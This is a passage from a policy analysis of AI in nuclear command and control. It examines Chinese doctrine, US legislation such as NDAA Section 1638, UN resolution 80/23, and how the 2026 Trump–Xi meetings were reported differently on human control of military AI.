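| Observed hardware | No public evidence | New radars and satellites, with unknown software | No public evidence |

Official policy is the best evidence of what Beijing will defend in public, but its wording is vague. In a 2021 position paper at the United Nations, China said that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time, but it did not say which systems were relevant. It used a similar phrase in its November 2025 white paper on arms control, which Saalman regards as a step back from the Lima language that explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons.

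Individual authors are freer to speculate, and their views may never reach a commander. Authors in PLA units are closer to real programs than university scholars are, but even their papers may describe prototypes that the PLA never adopts. Many scholars also draw heavily on American writing, as Saalman points out, so a Chinese article on AI in nuclear command may be mostly about the Pentagon's plans.

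Procurement is better evidence of intent because it involves money. Yuan, citing a February 2026 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writes that the PLA is increasing its efforts on AI decision support for command and on tools that predict events and track moving targets. But the PLA would probably not advertise its most sensitive nuclear contracts, and software it buys for a conventional war might never be used for nuclear command.

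Outsiders can be fairly sure from photographs that a radar or a silo field exists, but photographs do not show what software it runs. Saalman lists radars and early warning platforms among the Chinese systems thought to use AI, relying partly on technical, media and industry reports. Even if those reports are right, they do not show whether the AI is used to remove noise from images or to warn officers that China is under attack.

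### Would the PLA let a machine launch?

The Communist Party's insistence on central control is a strong reason to expect that China would not automate nuclear launch decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to hand consequential decisions to anyone or anything else. It says that the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone can authorize a launch, whereas Cunningham describes collective authorization. On either account, an automatic system would take the launch decision away from the Party's top leaders and leave it to rules that engineers had written in advance.

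A leader who feared dying in a first strike might still want such a system, because retaliation would not depend on the loyalty of surviving subordinates. This was part of the appeal of the Soviet Perimeter system. But China has other ways to prepare for the loss of its capital. The 2024 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute describes command posts in hardened bunkers, on vehicles and in aircraft. These keep people in command and do not require the leadership to trust a computer to determine whether an attack has happened.

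China's no-first-use policy, which Cheng says it still appears to follow, also favors human control, because a machine that launched on a false alarm would break that promise. This argument weakens as China prepares to launch before incoming missiles hit, but the risk of a false alarm is also a reason to have a person check the warning.

Chinese experts distrust untested systems for practical as well as ethical reasons. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* records their concern that untrustworthy AI could make the PLA less effective in a future war. The technical obstacles are especially severe in nuclear command, where engineers lack good training data and cannot test the whole system under realistic conditions, and adversaries have strong reasons to deceive it. Richter and Tom worry about China's warning system but think China is unlikely to maintain automated retaliation as part of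 it.

Others are less reassured and point to the possible effects of competition. Chen and Zhu warned in 2018 that an arms race might force countries to deploy unsafe AI. That year, Saalman told Gady that China's capabilities were a better guide to its intentions than its declarations. Saalman also questioned whether a human would have time to intervene in a very fast exchange of strikes, and added that this question did not apply only to China.

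The more plausible danger is that Chinese leaders keep the launch decision but come to depend on AI for all the information they base it on. Party control and the no-first-use policy are strong reasons to leave that decision to a person, but neither prevents the PLA from using AI to merge sensor data or draft options. Distrust of AI and the lack of good data are reasons against those uses, but the PLA may accept more risk there because a person still makes the final decision.

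## What both governments have said and done since Lima, 2025 to 2026

### American law and policy

In December 2024, about five weeks after the Lima meeting, Congress put a rule on AI and nuclear launch into the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets US military policy. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares it national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section is meant to protect the working of the weapons, the checks that a command is genuine, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. A positive action is presumably something a person has to do, such as turning a key, rather than just failing to object.

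Encode, an advocacy group, helped develop the section. Its statement, *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, calls the section the first US policy on AI in nuclear command and says it keeps final authorization firmly under human control. Both claims are slightly overstated. The Pentagon's 2022 pledge was already a policy, though not a law, and the section's wording assumes that the president decides but doesn't explicitly prohibit a machine from doing so.

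Congress also left out the part of the 2022 pledge that covered "informing" the president. Section 1638 requires no human role in assessing an attack or drafting the options. Its opening supports using AI to strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient, but cautions about the risk to strategic assets. The policy statement uses "should" throughout, and the section sets no penalty or reporting requirement.

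Some lawmakers wanted a firmer rule. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed to bar the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Her office's summary, *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026), argues that some military decisions are too consequential for machines "regardless of the merits" of AI. Unlike the usual argument that the software is unreliable, this one would still hold if the software became very good.

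In June the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its draft of the defense act for fiscal 2027. The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not take up Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons.

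| | Warning, targeting and options | The decision | Sending the order and launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 pledge (executive policy) | A human in the loop for all "critical" actions | The president decides | A human in the loop for all "critical" actions |
| Section 1638 (law) | Welcomes AI, with a general caution | Assumes that the president decides | "Positive human actions" |
| Senate committee's 2027 draft (not law) | No nuclear ban | No AI | No separate nuclear ban |

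The Senate committee's nuclear ban is close to the Lima sentence in scope, but it would bind the armed forces. Its prospects are uncertain. The House Armed Services Committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive, and would leave it more discretion. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's.

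Liang attributes the burst of bills to unease about the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered companies selling AI to the department to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

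On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The new memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Small Wars Journal said the rewrite might relax that standard for non-lethal or lower-risk systems and keep a human in the loop for lethal ones.

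The directive covers autonomy in weapons generally, so loosening it would not by itself change how the United States decides on nuclear use. But the nuclear rule in Biden's 2024 framework was also an executive rule, and those are easy to change. Section 1638 is weak, but repealing it would take another act of Congress.

### The United Nations vote of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-armed states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice, including that AI systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear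 weapons". It urges them to tell "relevant forums" about these policies voluntarily. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

The preamble takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges other countries to make similar ones. It describes the affirmation as concerning the development of AI "in the military field", which is closer to the American readout than to the Chinese one.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The opponents included six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, but not China. It is unclear from the UN account whether China abstained, voted in favor or did not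 vote, because the account does not list the supporters or abstainers, and 22 of the 193 members are in none of the three totals.

France and Britain voted against this text even though its preamble cites their own pledge of human control, which is broader than the Lima sentence. Their votes show that a government can oppose the text while accepting human control.

A government could object to the wording on several grounds, one of which is disarmament. The preamble calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and each of the three main paragraphs treats human control as a stopgap until elimination is achieved. A government that regards its arsenal as a lasting deterrent would be reluctant to endorse this language.

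The resolution's scope is also much wider than Lima's. Human control over "systems" could extend to a filter that removes noise from a radar signal, or to the software that routes a message to a submarine. The resolution neither bans AI from such tasks nor specifies how much oversight would be enough. A state that published how it had applied the principle might reveal something about its command network, although the resolution allows it to withhold details for national security reasons.

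A third objection is that the resolution moves the subject into multilateral bodies, where states without nuclear weapons are the majority. This probably mattered to the United States, which on the same day also voted against resolutions on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons. France and Britain opposed neither of those, so they probably objected to something in the nuclear text. The American vote is weaker evidence about nuclear policy, because the United States opposed all three resolutions.

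China's vote on the nuclear resolution is harder to infer. Beijing wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance, which would be a reason to vote yes. But it abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, and voting yes on the nuclear one would have meant supporting a call to publish doctrine about a command system it keeps secret. The General Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

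### Beijing and Washington, May and September 2026

The Trump administration was at first unenthusiastic about reviving the AI talks that Biden had begun, and its dealings with China on AI centered on chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs. That changed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI.

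The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had both discussed the idea on television. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting advanced models.

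Bessent wanted to keep AI models away from terrorists or criminals, a very different aim from that of the Lima sentence. Both governments face this danger, and they can address it without discussing their own forces. It had also become more pressing because of what Bessent described as a sudden jump in the power of the leading American models. None of these remarks mentioned nuclear command.

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own list of results afterwards, and the sections on AI match almost word for word. Both include a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "super intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and dates the next exchange "by" November. The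 Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), uses "AI" wherever the American text has "SI", and dates the exchange "in" November.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence." Beijing evidently did not feel bound to use that term in its own English text. The difference is trivial in itself, since both terms refer to the same technology, but it shows that an agreement announced by one government may look different in the other's version.

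Neither AI passage repeats the nuclear sentence from Lima. At the summit Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). In Geneva two years earlier, the Americans had complained about China's misuse of AI.

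The incident channel could matter for nuclear weapons, depending on what counts as an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what the threshold for using it is or what kind of notice each side would give. If a fault in Chinese warning software raised the alert level of China's missile force, and American satellites saw the missiles moving, the event would be an AI incident in the ordinary sense but also a military crisis, and officials might lose time working out whom to call.

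According to the Chinese list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum had still to be concluded, but the agreement was progress after nearly three years in which China had given no substantive answer to Washington's 2023 proposal for a crisis hotline.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent said on CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip and said that competition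 over AI would not affect it.

The Chinese account is different. China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Xinhua report on the PLA's English-language site, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view and mentions neither an agreement on AI nor any military use of AI. The only new agreement it reports is to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole.

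| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Shenzhen, according to Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" and "major military actions" | AI in general |
| What humans must do | Keep control | Be involved | Keep control |
| Form | An affirmation by both presidents, in both governments' readouts | An agreement described in a television interview | Something Xi said the countries should do |
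| Nuclear weapons | Named | Not named | Not named |

Bessent may have been right despite Beijing's silence. The Chinese readout from Lima also left out what the White House reported on military AI, and China may prefer not to publish what its president says on the subject. Bessent was also well placed to know, having worked with Chinese officials on the incident channel before the September summit. But other governments can quote the Lima sentence back to Beijing because it is in China's own readout, which they cannot do with a remark by the American treasury secretary.

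In principle, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima commitment. If software launched conventional missiles at an American air base without human approval, that would violate the rule Bessent described but not the Lima commitment. A conventional war between the two countries is the most likely path to a nuclear one, so limiting automated attacks in such a war could do more for nuclear safety than another promise about nuclear launch decisions.

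The human role is weaker, though. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike that a program has already planned is "involved", but few people would call that control. Bessent's phrase about decisions "that SI makes" even allows the machine to decide, as long as a person takes part somehow.

The word "major" is also ambiguous. A nuclear launch is a major military action by any standard, so the understanding must include it. A drone's attack on a single truck it has picked out itself probably is not, but the first half of Bessent's account covers "any" military decision. The Pentagon's conduct suggests the narrower reading, because it spent the early part of the year fighting a contractor's ban on use in fully autonomous weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the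 arrangement would work.

The two governments showed little sign of intending to turn it into binding rules. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two presidents took opposite positions on international rules for AI.

### What a next agreement could contain

The simplest next step would be for both governments to publish the same statement, repeating the Lima commitment and adding the one Bessent described. Trump and Xi could do this at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet again in mid-December. It would require no change in either country's forces, and diplomats could settle the wording in advance, as they did for Lima. But without changes to those forces, the statement would do little about the use of AI in warning and planning.

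An agreement covering those uses would have to be selective, because a complete ban on AI in nuclear command looks out of reach. Congress has formally welcomed AI in early warning, and PLA researchers are designing software to fuse data from different sensors. Limits on particular functions are more plausible. One, suggested by Gillibrand's bill, would apply to targeting. Another would bar software from sending a launch order unless a person has acted, which section 1638 already nearly requires on the American side. A third would require warning officers to see satellite and radar readings separately before any program combines them.

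Such rules would be as hard to verify as the Lima statement, but they might still be worth having. A country that acts on a false alarm endangers itself as well as its target, so each side has its own reasons to comply. Those reasons are weakest for safeguards that slow down a launch decision.

States can also act without negotiating. Resolution 80/23 asks nuclear-armed governments to publish how they keep humans in control, and the United States has done part of this through its 2022 review and section 1638, even though it voted against the resolution. China could issue a comparable statement about its forces. This would be most useful if China specified whether human control extends to the assessment that an attack is under way.

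The two communication channels need less new diplomacy, because both governments have already agreed to them in principle. The governments could define an AI incident to include malfunctions in warning and command systems, and decide in advance which office answers the call. A call would help most when a country knows that its own system has failed and wants to explain before the other side reacts. It would help less when a leader's screens show incoming missiles, because the leader would have only minutes to ask about them and the other side would deny an attack whether or not one was under way.
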